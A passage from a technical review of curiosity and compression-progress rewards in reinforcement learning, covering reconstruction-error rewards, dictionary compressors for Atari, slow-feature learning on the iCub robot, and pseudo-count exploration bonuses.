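The error grows only while the two blocks overlap, so a car on top of the hill earns no more than a car parked just beside the prototype. The reward can therefore lead a controller to places that no prototype covers, but it has no built-in direction towards the goal.

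It also does not account for speed. The car needs speed to get up the hill, but a controller that passes a familiar spot faster than any before it produces a familiar picture and earns no reward for the speed. It earns a reward only if the extra momentum later carries the car to an unfamiliar spot.

Eight prototypes are also too few to cover every car position. A prototype that has averaged two separate positions contains two half-bright cars. Its error is 2.25 for either of those positions and 6.75 for a third that overlaps neither. Even without noise, some error therefore remains for positions the compressor has seen many times, and the reward there never falls to zero.

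Changing backgrounds cause more trouble. If the light flickers and all 450 pixels change by 0.2, d is ½ × 450 × 0.04, or 9, which equals the largest error a moving car can cause in the first example. A controller could collect as much reward from a flickering light as from reaching a new part of the hill, and the prototypes would begin to store lighting conditions instead of car positions.

The code has a related weakness called aliasing, which means that different situations look the same to the controller. A single picture doesn't show whether the car is rolling left or right, though recurrent connections can resolve this. The compressor adds to the aliasing when it gives different pictures the same code. If each of the eight prototypes showed one sharp car, a car that overlapped none of them would differ from every prototype by exactly 18 pixels, so the controller would receive the same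 eight numbers whether the car was on the left slope or the right. Averaging blurs the prototypes, so each one responds to a wider stretch of the hill. This reduces the problem but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

### A reward for error, with progress as the remedy

The paper acknowledges that its reward is vulnerable to the noisy TV problem. It proposes rewarding progress instead of error, which would make the system consistent with Schmidhuber's theory.

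The change would be fairly easy to make in this system. The compressor already trains between generations, so one could store each controller's image, measure its error before and after the training, and reward the difference. But evolution could then rank the controllers only after the training. One would also have to decide how to divide the credit among 20 images that train the same eight prototypes. Later experiments in noisy visual worlds have tested progress rewards directly.

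Basing the reward on the single worst image makes the flaw worse, because a controller can earn the full intrinsic reward by seeing just one frame of static in a run of 500 steps.

### Later systems that reward reconstruction error

*Autoencoder-augmented Neuroevolution for Visual Doom Playing* (Alvernaz and Togelius, 2017) applied the method to the three-dimensional video game Doom. The compressor was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer. It reduced images of 57,600 values to 128 numbers, and a controller with 2,208 evolved weights took those numbers as input. The player had to survive in a room full of acid by collecting health packs and avoiding red jars, which acted as mines.

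Alvernaz and Togelius used two rewards in sequence instead of adding them together. For the first 30 generations, fitness was the average pixel error of the reconstructions. After about a million frames, they switched to the number of frames survived. The first stage was meant to collect varied training images for the autoencoder. Because the second stage dropped the intrinsic reward, that reward could not distort the final policy and needed no weight.

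The controllers survived for 516 frames on average, compared with 363 for controllers evolved on random input. Deep Q-learning directly from pixels worked better in the same environment, with scores of 1,000 to 1,500. Alvernaz and Togelius did not run their system without the first 30 generations, so the contribution of the intrinsic reward remains unknown.

The autoencoder reproduced the health packs but often lost the red jars, probably because the jars appeared less often. An object can contribute very little to the average reconstruction error even if it is deadly to the agent.

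The researchers then got a better code by accident, when they fed in the images for some runs with the width and colour dimensions confused. The resulting autoencoder made blurrier reconstructions and hardly showed the red jars, yet the controllers that used it survived for 647 frames. Its code was sparser, with the 128 values adding up to 12.7 on an average frame, compared with 24.3 for the normal autoencoder. Alvernaz and Togelius suggest that concentrating the information in fewer values made evolution faster. The two autoencoders also differed in other ways, so sparsity may not be the whole reason, but the result shows that a more accurate compressor does not always give a better controller.

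A robotics study provided the missing test of the reward, although it had no task reward. In *Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space*, Paolo, Laflaquière and colleagues (2019) evolved collections of policies to reach as many different places as possible. An autoencoder compressed the last camera image of each run to a code of ten numbers. In each round, the algorithm selected policies by one of two criteria, chosen at random. The criteria were the image's reconstruction error and its novelty, which was the average distance between its code and the codes of the 15 most similar earlier policies.

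With both criteria, the policies covered 66% of the positions in a maze, 42% of the positions a four-legged robot could reach, and 39% of the positions a robot arm could push a cube to. A search that knew the true positions covered 73%, 56% and 64%, respectively. When Paolo and colleagues used reconstruction error alone, coverage fell for the maze and the arm but rose for the four-legged robot.

Paolo and colleagues explain the exception in the same way as the car example. The robot's body takes up more of the image than its legs, so moving the body changes the reconstruction error more. Searching for large errors therefore moved the robot around, and it worked here because the body's position was what mattered. The search for novel codes also moved the robot around at first, but once the autoencoder had learned to draw the legs, the search produced many different leg positions in places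 the robot had already reached. Paolo and colleagues call the sensitivity to such distractions a major limitation.

Researchers still use rewards of this type. Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, replace squared pixel error with 1 − SSIM, where SSIM measures how similar two images are in structure. They add this to the error of a model that predicts the next code, and add the sum to the task reward without a weight. They also use the same sum to choose which past experiences the agent trains on most often.

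On five simulated control tasks, using the sum for both purposes gave the best results overall. But in a running task, choosing the experiences was enough, and a reward for prediction error made performance worse. One comparison agent received the sum as a reward while training on ordinary random samples of experience, but none received reconstruction error alone in that setting, so the study does not isolate the effect of the reward the 2011 team used. Noise also remains a problem with the new index, because an autoencoder cannot reproduce the structure of a frame of static, and 1 − SSIM stays high for as long as the static continues.

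### A dictionary that grows during play

The Atari work of 2019 and 2021 has the same first author as the mountain car paper and also uses vector quantization, but its goal was to find out how small a controller could be if another component handled the images. He and two colleagues reduced each game screen to 70 by 80 grey pixels, or 5,600 numbers, and designed a new compressor.

A fixed set of prototypes does not suit a game with several levels. The compressor cannot learn what a second-level enemy looks like until a controller has beaten the first level, and no controller can do that until the compressor recognises first-level enemies. The new method, Increasing Dictionary Vector Quantization, therefore starts with an empty dictionary and adds prototypes, called centroids, as the controllers discover new images. It never changes a centroid after adding it.

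A second algorithm, Direct Residuals Sparse Coding, turns an image into a string of zeros and ones with one digit for each centroid. It works as follows:

1. Set all digits to 0 and treat the whole image as the residual, the part still to be encoded.
2. Find the centroid most similar to the residual and set its digit to 1.
3. Subtract that centroid from the residual, and replace any negative values with 0.
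4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the residual is small enough or the code has reached its maximum number of ones.

Between generations, the system encodes a sample of the images that the controllers have seen. If the residual of an image exceeds a threshold, the system adds that residual as a new centroid.

For example, on a screen of four pixels, the first centroid might be a plain background, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A bright object then appears in the third pixel, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5). Subtracting the background leaves (0, 0, 0.4, 0), which becomes the second centroid, and the code for this screen is 11. When the object moves to the fourth pixel, the algorithm again picks the background and then the second centroid, because it is the closest match left. The code is still 11, so the controller cannot tell the two screens apart. But the residual of 0.4 in the fourth pixel is above the threshold,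 so it becomes a third centroid. From then on, the two screens have the codes 110 and 101.

The compressor thus removes this case of aliasing by adding to its dictionary. But it needs a separate centroid for each place where an object appears, because the method cannot reuse a centroid for the same object in a new position. Cuccu and colleagues report that most games ended with 30 to 50 centroids, while games with many small moving parts needed over 100. Their computer ran poorly above 150.

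Step 3 sets the method apart from ordinary compression because the algorithm ignores negative values, which mark where the reconstruction contains something the image does not. The authors describe the aim as "distinction over precision", because the controller needs to tell situations apart and nobody needs to look at the reconstructed picture. The algorithm also discards any object darker than the background, since such an object leaves only negative values. If a dark object was present in the first frame and then moves, the code can register the bright patch it leaves behind but not its new position.

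### Letting the controller grow with its input

Each new centroid adds a digit to the code and therefore an input to the controller. Cuccu and colleagues give the new connections a weight of zero, so the enlarged network initially computes the same outputs from the old digits as before. Evolution can then select nonzero weights if the new digit is useful.

The evolutionary algorithm also has to accommodate the new weights. The Atari system used exponential natural evolution strategies, which track the correlations between all pairs of weights. For each new weight, the researchers set the mean and the correlations with other weights to zero, and the variance to 0.0001. The small variance lets the search start exploring the new weight without disrupting what it has learned about the others.

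This partly solves the problem that a compressor changes the meaning of its code as it learns. Old centroids never move, and new digits have no effect at first. But when the algorithm encodes an old image with a larger dictionary, it may choose a new centroid in place of an old one. A digit that used to be 1 then becomes 0, and the controller responds differently to a screen it has seen before.

The controller had a single layer with one neuron for each possible action in the game, so between 6 and 18 neurons. With 150 centroids, it had roughly 1,000 to 3,000 weights. The agent took the action whose neuron had the highest output.

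### Scores and network sizes

The tests used modest resources. Populations had 18 to 42 members, and each run lasted 100 generations. A game ended after 200 decisions, or 1,000 frames, which is about 17 seconds of play at the console's normal speed. A run took two to three hours on one machine with 32 processor cores.

The 2021 paper compares its results on 15 games with those of other evolutionary methods. HyperNEAT evolves a small network that generates the weights of a larger one, and OpenAI ES evolves the weights of a deep network directly. The table shows the results for eight of the games.

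| Game | HyperNEAT | OpenAI ES | Few neurons | Average human | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1,762 | 4,041 | 4,600 | 7,243 | 8 |
| Qbert | 695 | 147.5 | 1,250 | 13,455 | 6 |
| Gravitar | 370 | 805 | 1,100 | 3,351 | 18 |
| Fishing Derby | −49 | −49 | −10 | −39 | 18 |
| Space Invaders | 1,251 | 678.5 | 830 | 1,669 | 6 |
| Kangaroo | 800 | 11,200 | 1,200 | 3,035 | 18 |
| Demon Attack | 3,590 | 1,166.5 | 325 | 1,971 | 6 |
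| Enduro | 93.6 | 95 | 7.4 | 861 | 9 |

Across the 15 games, the tiny networks beat both methods in four, came between them in four and lost to both in seven. They beat the average human score only in Fishing Derby. Agent57, a much larger system from 2020 that surpassed the human average on all 57 standard Atari games, scored 908,264 in Phoenix. The comparisons are rough, because the other scores come from papers with different settings and the limit of 1,000 frames prevents an agent from collecting many points. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* notes that longer games would have raised the scores in most cases. In Qbert, however, the score rose only from 1,250 to 1,450 with 300 generations, twice the population and no limit on steps.

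The authors regard the small size of their networks as their main result. HyperNEAT used about 3,034 neurons and 906,000 connections, and OpenAI ES used about 650 neurons and 436,000 connections. The new controllers had 36 to 108 times fewer neurons and at least 145 times fewer connections than OpenAI ES.

These figures leave out the compressor. Each centroid is an image of 5,600 numbers, so a dictionary of 40 centroids holds 224,000 numbers and one of 150 holds 840,000. With the dictionary included, the whole system is about as large as the networks it is meant to shrink. The comparison still supports the narrower conclusion, drawn by Cuccu and colleagues, that the decisions alone need very few neurons, because the encoder only compares and subtracts images and so can hardly make decisions about the game. Copying the centroids straight from the residuals also takes far less computation than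 evolving the same number of weights.

Small controllers are also easier to inspect. Each digit of the code refers to a particular picture, and each weight connects a digit to a particular action. A large weight between "this object is here" and "move left" gives a first idea of what the controller does, although the recurrent connections make the weights harder to interpret.

### What remained of the intrinsic reward

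The Atari system dropped the intrinsic reward and used a controller's total game score as its fitness. Only the compressor still used reconstruction error, adding a new centroid when the residual was large.

This protects the controller from the noisy TV problem, since it gets no reward for finding strange images. Noise can still fill the compressor's dictionary with useless images, because a flashing screen leaves a new residual each time, and each residual above the threshold adds a centroid. The controller then has more inputs and therefore more weights, which slows the evolutionary algorithm, since its computing time grows with the cube of the number of weights. Cuccu and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails in games with scrolling backgrounds, flashes or moving decorations. They left out games with a three-dimensional perspective for a similar reason.

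The Atari results fit the earlier finding on the mountain car, where the code saved time in general and the reward mattered only when the task fitness was flat. Even random play earns points in most of the 15 games, so evolution could usually select on differences in score. The results therefore show that a compressor can be useful without supplying a reward. The researchers did not test the reward in a game where early play earns nothing, so it might still be useful there.

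Other work has also used compressed codes without a reward for compression. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a compressor and a model of how the codes change over time, then evolved a small controller that used the model's features as input. They could also train the controller entirely inside the model's simulation and then transfer it to the real environment.

A compressor for controllers does not have to aim for accurate reconstruction. In *Evolving deep unsupervised convolutional networks for vision-based reinforcement learning*, Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2014) evolved a compressor whose outputs had to differ as much as possible from one image to another, since the aim, as in the Atari system, was to keep images distinguishable. This compressor let them use extremely small recurrent controllers for a task that had previously required networks with over a million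 weights.

*Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) applies vector quantization to learned codes instead of pixels. A network encodes an observation as a short vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Distances between learned codes need not have the problem seen with the car, where distances levelled off as soon as two objects stopped overlapping. The codebook divides a robot's possible behaviours into cells, rather than doing either of the compressor's two earlier jobs, and evolution looks for the best controller in each cell.

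None of these compressors learns which details the controller needs. Cuccu and colleagues point out that in Doom, reconstruction error was higher when the walls had a complicated texture such as brick. An autoencoder will use part of its code to represent the bricks, and a reward for reconstruction error will lead the agent to look at them. Cuccu and colleagues suggest guiding the compressor with a signal from the controller, so that it keeps the details that affect the agent's decisions. In 2021 they called this a major unsolved problem.

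## A humanoid robot rewarded for learning slow features from video

Between 2011 and 2017, Varun Kompella, Matthew Luciw, Schmidhuber and several colleagues built a series of systems for the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot with a camera in each eye. Like the mountain car's controllers, the robot used a short code instead of pixels. But its code consisted of features that change slowly, and it was rewarded mainly for improving those features rather than for large errors.

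### Outputs that change slowly

When the iCub moves its arm across a table, many pixels change in every frame, but a cup on the table may stay upright for hundreds of frames before it falls over. Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002, searches for functions of the image whose outputs change as slowly as possible, on the assumption that objects and their positions change more slowly than pixels do. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* (2026) presents this principle as one of the main theories of how young children learn to recognise objects.

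Formally, the method takes a stream of images x(t) and looks for functions g₁ to g_J. Each output yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(x(t)) should make

Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨ẏⱼ²⟩

as small as possible. Here ẏⱼ is the change in the output from one time step to the next, and the angle brackets denote an average over time. The outputs must also satisfy three constraints:

- zero mean: ⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0
- unit variance: ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1
- no correlation: ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for i < j

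Without the first two constraints, the slowest output would be a constant, which carries no information about the image. The third constraint stops one feature from duplicating another.

Suppose a cup stands upright for 50 frames and lies on its side for the next 50. An output of −1 for the upright cup and +1 for the fallen cup has zero mean and unit variance. It changes once, by 2, so Δ is 4/99, or about 0.04. An output that alternates between −1 and +1 on every frame satisfies the same constraints, but its Δ is 4. The method therefore selects the output that tracks the cup. It uses the order of the frames only during training, and can then compute the feature from a single image.

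A slow feature has no decoder, so the system cannot reconstruct the image from the value that means "toppled". In *AutoIncSFA and Vision-based Developmental Learning for Humanoid Robots*, Kompella, Pape and colleagues (2011) connect the method to Schmidhuber's theory by arguing that any stable property a slow feature captures reflects a regularity that would allow better compression of the observations. Their argument is plausible, but none of the iCub systems calculated a code length.

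### Training on one image at a time

The standard algorithm applies principal component analysis twice. This method finds the directions in which data vary most. The first pass rescales the images so that they vary equally in every direction. The second finds the directions in which the differences between successive rescaled images vary least, and these are the slow features. Both passes require all the data in advance and a covariance matrix, which holds a number for every pair of pixels, or 50,005,000 numbers for images of 100 by 100 pixels.

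Kompella, Luciw and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Incremental Slow Feature Analysis*, replaced both passes with small updates after each image. Their version stores only the directions themselves, at 10,000 numbers each, so ten principal components take 100,000 numbers. If ż is the latest change in the rescaled image and η is the learning rate, the update for the slowest feature w is

w ← (1 − η)w − η(ż·w)ż,

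after which the algorithm rescales w to length 1. The product ż·w measures how much the feature's output has just changed. The update subtracts some of the direction of that change from w, so over time w turns towards directions in which the input changes little.

The incremental version also recovers from rare events. In one test, a single extreme value among 75,000 data points ruined the batch algorithm's first feature, while the incremental version's first feature recovered.

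In the first robot tests, Kompella, Pape and their colleagues passed the images through an autoencoder before extracting slow features. A person walked back and forth in front of a real iCub, and a door in the background opened once in 3,000 images. The door took up about 1.5% of the picture and the person about 30%. The slowest feature of a layered batch system tracked the door, but with the autoencoder the slowest feature tracked the person, because the autoencoder had already discarded small details. This helped because the researchers were interested in the person, who was also the largest moving object.

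In another test, the robot moved one joint at random until it knocked over a cup. After 70 attempts, or about 7,000 images, the slowest feature had one value for an upright cup and another for a fallen one, regardless of where the arm was.

### The curiosity loop

In 2012, Kompella, Luciw and colleagues, in *Autonomous Learning of Abstractions using Curiosity-Driven Modular Incremental Slow Feature Analysis*, added an intrinsic reward. Their system, Curious Dr. MISFA, has several behaviours to choose from, such as moving the left arm or the right arm at random. Each behaviour produces its own stream of images. The system repeats the following steps:

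1. The robot carries out the current behaviour for a while.
2. If a stored module, meaning a set of features with its error model, already fits the images, the robot gets no reward and the system does no training.
3. Otherwise, a single trainable module learns from the images.
4. The robot receives a reward equal to the fall in that module's error.
5. The robot decides whether to stay with the behaviour or switch to another one at random.
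6. Once the error drops below a threshold, the system freezes the module, stores it, and starts a new one.

To calculate the error, the system divides the arm's positions into bins and keeps a few typical feature values for each bin, such as one for an upright cup and one for a fallen cup. The error in a bin is the distance from the current output to the nearest typical value, and the total error is the sum over all bins. An unstable feature gives a large error because its outputs keep moving away from the typical values.

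The reward is learning progress rather than, strictly, compression progress. It compares the error on a new image with the error stored when the arm was last in the same bin, so the old and new modules are not tested on the same data. Schmidhuber had warned about rewards that depend on the choice of successive images, and a related problem appeared on the robot. Luciw, Kompella and colleagues found in *An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations* (2013) that the slowest feature could encode which behaviour the robot was carrying out, so the robot could make progress by switching back and forth between behaviours. To counter this, they gave the robot two episodes of experience when it stayed with a behaviour and one when it switched.

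Freezing a module protects its features from being overwritten when the robot looks at something else, so the iCub system does not need Schmidhuber's compute-intensive full-record score to discourage forgetting. The policy also gets a code whose meaning stays fixed. But a frozen module can't improve, and if the scene changes so much that the module no longer fits, the system has to learn another one.

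### Easy streams first, noise last

The reward favours streams on which the error falls fastest, so the robot should learn easy streams before hard ones. Luciw and colleagues derived a measure of difficulty that allowed them to test this prediction. If λₙ is the variance of the changes along the slowest direction and λₙ₋₁ is the variance along the next slowest, the measure is

Ω = 1 − η(λₙ₋₁ − λₙ) / (1 − η − ηλₙ).

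Each update shrinks the part of the second-slowest direction still mixed into the feature by a factor of roughly Ω. A stream is easy to learn from when its slowest component is much slower than the next one, because Ω is then further below 1.

The researchers hid four signals in five streams of 20-by-20-pixel images. Signal A appeared in two streams, B and C in one each, and the fifth stream changed too irregularly for the method to learn. The halving times in the table are calculated from Ω.

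| Signal | Ω | Updates to halve the unwanted part | Passes through 1,000 images needed to learn | Order in 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9933 | About 100 | 2–3 | First in all 25 |
| B | 0.9988 | About 580 | About 15 | Second in 18, third in 7 |
| C | 0.9997 | About 2,300 | About 40 | Third in 18, second in 7 |

Once the system had stored a module for A, the expected reward fell for both streams that contained A. At the end of each run only the irregular stream remained, and its error never fell far enough for the system to store a module for it. In an earlier test with two regular signals and one random one, the 2012 system learned both regular signals before it turned to the random one, where it learned little beyond the average.

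The experiments on the real iCub used greyscale images of 75 by 100 pixels. Luciw and colleagues gave the robot two behaviours. In one, its arm knocked over a cup, which fell in much the same way each time. In the other, the arm pushed an object that could roll in different directions. The cup was slightly easier by their measure, with an Ω of 0.9982 against 0.9988 for the pushed object, and the robot learned the cup first in 14 of 15 runs. In an earlier experiment, from 2012, a simulated iCub also learned to encode toppling before pushing. Neither experiment included a stream of pure noise.

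*Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids* (Kompella and Wiskott, 2017) studies a setting closer to the noisy TV problem. Kompella and Wiskott compare their agent to a viewer who can watch one television channel at a time and must work out which channels are worth learning. Their simulated iCub could turn its head to three positions and received images of 128 by 48 pixels. One object jumped between two positions at a regular rate, another wandered slowly in one direction, and a third moved at random. In all 10 trials, the robot learned the regular object first, then the wandering one, and never completed a module for the random one.

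Kompella and Wiskott also fixed a weakness of the original loop, which could switch away from a stream before finishing its module. The progress reward shrinks as a module nears completion, and the older system lowered its estimate for the current stream but left its estimates for the other streams unchanged. They changed how the system averages rewards and added an "expert" reward, which is large when the features have almost stopped changing. They also based progress on the size of the changes in the features, which removed the need for arm-position bins.

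The expert reward makes the agent slower to notice better options. In tests on simple signals, an easier stream appeared while the agent was learning another. With the strongest expert reward, the agent switched to the new stream only if it was making at least about 89% of its choices at random. Without the expert reward, about 65% was enough.

### From a feature to a skill

A feature that distinguishes an upright cup from a fallen one does not tell the robot how to knock the cup over. Kompella, Stollenga and colleagues (2015), in *Continual Curiosity-Driven Skill Acquisition from High-Dimensional Video Inputs for Humanoid Robots*, solved this by giving each frozen feature a reward of its own:

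r(t) = |y(t) − y(t − 1)|.

The slow feature's output stays nearly constant while the arm moves. When the cup falls, the output jumps from one end of its range to the other, for example from −1.5 to 1.5, and the robot earns a reward of 3. The robot therefore learns a skill that changes the feature, even though the feature was trained to change as little as possible. If the same reward were computed from raw pixels, it would lead the robot to a flickering light, but a slow feature is unaffected by most fast changes.

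The robot had six actions. It could move its hand in four directions between the 50 points of a 10 by 5 grid, close the hand or open it. It began with a single behaviour, a random walk over the grid. After the system froze the first feature, it split the feature's output into two states, giving 100 combinations of hand position and cup state. It then learned from experience which actions led from one combination to another and which produced large jumps in the feature, and used this to calculate the best action for each combination.

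The resulting policy moved the hand into the cup. After the cup fell, the policy moved the hand far to the right, because the experimenter happened to put the cup back only when the hand was there. Putting the cup back also made the feature jump, so the robot had learned to use the experimenter as part of its environment.

Each new skill adds two behaviours to the robot's choices. One carries out the skill and then explores. The other explores first around the places where the skill had earned the most reward. This exploration uses a reward for error. As long as the stored modules fit what the robot sees, the robot heads for places where their error is high. Once the error passes a threshold, the robot moves at random.

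After learning to topple the cup, the robot explored near it and eventually closed its hand at the right point. The topple module did not fit the images from this successful grasp, so the robot repeated the grasp. It succeeded in 77 of 91 attempts, with most of the failures near the beginning. The system then learned a feature that indicated whether the hand held the cup, and a skill for grasping it.

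Finally, the researchers added a task reward for dropping the cup at any of five grid points. The behaviour that began with the grasp skill made this reward much easier to find, and the robot learned to pick up the cup and place it.

### Hand-built parts and missing comparisons

The robot learned the meaning of its images from scratch, but researchers had simplified almost everything else. The table compares the four robot experiments that used the curiosity loop.

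| Year | Robot | Behaviours at the start | Learned, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Simulated | 2 arm movements | Features for toppling, then pushing |
| 2013 | Real | 2 arm movements | Features for toppling, then pushing, in 14 of 15 runs |
| 2015 | Real | 1 random walk | Skills for toppling, grasping, then placing a cup |
| 2017 | Simulated | 3 head positions | Features for a regular object, then a wandering one |

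The 2015 experiment started with the fewest behaviours, but it relied on a map of poses the researchers had computed beforehand. The map reduced the 41 joints of the upper body to the hand's position on a plane above the table. It also kept the palm level, the left hand out of the way and the head pointed at the table. The scene contained one cup, which a person kept returning to roughly the same place. Kompella and colleagues acknowledge that the "grasp" skill applies to this cylindrical cup at this location. They expect moving the cup during training to produce a more general skill, but did not test this.

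A precursor system, described in *Explore to See, Learn to Perceive, Get the Actions for Free* (2014), needed even more help. For its grasping experiment, Kompella, Stollenga and colleagues supplied a behaviour that explored close to the cup and stored the topple module in advance. The later system made a real advance by generating both itself.

Rewarding progress made little difference in the 2015 experiment. At first the robot had only one behaviour, so it would have learned to topple the cup without any curiosity reward. During the grasping stage it had three, but two mostly led to toppling, which the stored module already covered. Blocking rewards for familiar images was therefore enough to steer the robot to the third behaviour. Since none of the three produced endless noise, a reward for error would probably have led to the same choice.

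Kompella and colleagues also did not run the robot without intrinsic motivation. Instead, they calculated that random exploration has a 1 in 300 chance of picking up the cup and then a 1 in 60 chance of dropping it in the right place. The combined chance is 1 in 18,000, or about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, which they give as roughly 10⁻⁵. They treated hand positions and actions as independent random draws, although a real random walk moves only one grid point at a time. Learning to grasp took about 8,000 observations, on top of those needed to learn to topple. A fair comparison would give the same total experience to a random explorer, which might then find the reward occasionally. The skills would save more time if the robot could reuse them for many tasks, but the experiment included only one.

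The 2013 work has a similar gap. Luciw and colleagues state that the system cannot learn any meaningful features if it explores at random, but they do not report a run with random exploration. They criticise a rival iCub model by Baldassarre and colleagues for the same omission. The gap is more serious because the 2013 robot experiment had no noise stream, and a progress reward should have its clearest advantage over other rewards when noise is present.

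There is better evidence that slow features are a useful code. *Reinforcement Learning on Slow Features of High-Dimensional Input Streams* (2010) reports that an agent given slow features of images learned a control task about as well as one given a precise, hand-designed description of the situation. The slow-feature agent learned from task rewards, so the result supports the usefulness of the features, not the curiosity loop.

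Kompella and colleagues consider comparing intrinsic rewards without an external goal an ill-posed problem. Counting skills would be misleading, because a system with cruder features might acquire many skills that together do no more than one skill of a better system. They proposed benchmarks in which a robot first explores without knowing the tasks it will be tested on, and researchers then measure how well its skills help to solve them.

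## Image probability models and exploration in Atari games

The iCub systems rewarded learning progress without calculating a code length. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) built a reward from code lengths for Atari game screens. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to each image, and measured how much an image's probability rose when the model trained on it. They converted this rise into an estimate of how often the agent had been in a similar situation before.

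### Why an agent cannot count images

Counting visits works well in small environments. If an environment has 100 states, the agent can count its visits N to each one and receive a bonus proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus is larger in rarely visited states. Statistical uncertainty about a state shrinks at the same rate, which lets theorists bound how far such an agent falls short of the best policy.

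If an agent counts how often it has seen each image, almost every count stays at zero or one. An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels, and an enemy that moves by one pixel produces a new image. An agent that passes the same ladder a hundred times, with the enemies in different places each time, sees a hundred different images and counts each of them once.

A useful count therefore has to carry over to similar images. A density model can do this, because training it on one picture of the ladder usually makes other pictures of the ladder more probable. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that when there are more possible observations than an agent can ever encounter, which ones it treats as novel depends entirely on how the model generalises.

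Bellemare and colleagues used a simple density model called CTS, after the compression method context tree switching. They reduced each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. The model has a separate predictor for every location, which predicts the pixel there from up to four neighbours above and to the left. It multiplies the 1,764 resulting probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. It ignores the order of the frames, so it is not a world model. It is crude compared with neural networks, but it learns very quickly because it works by counting.

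### Prediction gain as saved code length

Let ρ(x) be the probability that the model gives to image x before training on it, and ρ′(x) the probability after training on it once. The prediction gain is

PG(x) = log ρ′(x) − log ρ(x).

With base-2 logarithms, the image's code length is −log₂ ρ(x) before training and −log₂ ρ′(x) afterwards. The prediction gain is the first length minus the second, which is the number of bits that training saves on that image. Bellemare and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give the same quantity in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

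They describe prediction gain as a variant of Schmidhuber's compression progress. It compares the old and new models on the same data, as he requires, but uses a single image instead of the whole record. An agent can therefore calculate the reward at every step, but the reward doesn't reflect what the model forgets about other images. The reward also ignores the size of the model, so memorising an image counts as much as finding a pattern in it.

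### From a gain to a number of visits

Suppose the density model behaved like a tally. If image x had appeared N times in n̂ frames, its probability would be N/n̂, and one more appearance would raise both numbers by one:

ρ = N / n̂ and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

The model supplies ρ and ρ′, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. The first gives n̂ = N/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N gives

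N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Bellemare and colleagues call N the pseudo-count. If the model's probability for each image is the fraction of frames in which it has appeared, the formula returns the true count. For an image that appeared once in 100 frames, ρ is 1/100 and ρ′ is 2/101. The numerator and denominator both equal 99/10,100, so N is 1.

| Appearances in 100 frames | ρ | ρ′ | Prediction gain (nats) | N | 1/√N |
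|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2/101 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 11/101 | 0.085 | 10 | 0.32 |

Real images have such small probabilities that 1 − ρ′ is practically 1. The pseudo-count then depends only on the ratio of ρ′ to ρ, and N ≈ 1/(e^PG − 1). If training raises the probability of a new image from 10⁻³⁰⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰⁰, PG is 0.41 nats and N is 2. This exact image has never appeared, but the model has learned as much about it from similar images as it would from two appearances if it only counted exact matches.

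Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for the next 250,000, and then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at first and then grew roughly in proportion to the real count, even though the cars were in different positions each time. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting point about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. Both pseudo-counts were far below these totals, and the ratio between them was also wrong.

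### How the three measures compare

Prediction gain is also related to information gain. The theorem that connects them applies to a mixture model, which averages the predictions of several density models and adjusts their weights by Bayes' rule as images arrive. Each model in the mixture must be "learning-positive", meaning that training on an image never lowers the probability it gives to that image. If the pseudo-count comes from this mixture, then for every image

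IG ≤ PG ≤ 1/N and PG ≤ 1/√N,

where IG is the information gain.

The first inequality holds because the prediction gain equals the information gain plus two terms that cannot be negative. One measures how far a second appearance of the image would shift the weights, and the other is the average prediction gain of the individual models. The other inequalities follow from the definition of N, which gives 1/N = (e^PG − 1)/(1 − ρ′). This is at least e^PG − 1, which is at least as large as both PG and PG².

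For example, if two fixed models have equal weights and give an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their mixture gives it 0.5. After the image appears, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture's probability for the same image rises to 0.82. The information gain is 0.37 nats and the prediction gain is 0.49 nats. N is 0.28, so 1/√N is 1.89 and 1/N is 3.56. When N is greater than 1, 1/√N is larger than 1/N.

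The theorem implies that an agent may stop exploring too early if it relies on rewards based on progress, such as prediction gain or information gain. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had shown in 2009 that a bonus no larger than a constant multiple of 1/N fades too quickly to guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, and both gains fall below that limit. Bellemare and colleagues therefore used 1/√N. The problem concerns rewards for immediate gains, and they cite an earlier proof that maximising the sum of all future information gains does lead to optimal behaviour.

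They also compared the bonuses on 60 Atari games. Prediction gain did well early in training, but 1/√N and 1/N had caught up by 50 million frames, and 1/√N was ahead by 200 million. Prediction gain still did better than no bonus, so compression progress on single images was a useful reward, though not the best one that the same density model could provide.

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) drew a more direct link. It showed that compression improvement equals information gain with the old and new beliefs swapped in the formula, provided the model's approximate beliefs match the exact Bayesian ones.

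### Fifteen rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge was the main test because random play almost never scores in it. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, avoid a creature, fetch a key and return to open one of two doors.

The agent was a deep Q-learning network, known as DQN, with the bonus

0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

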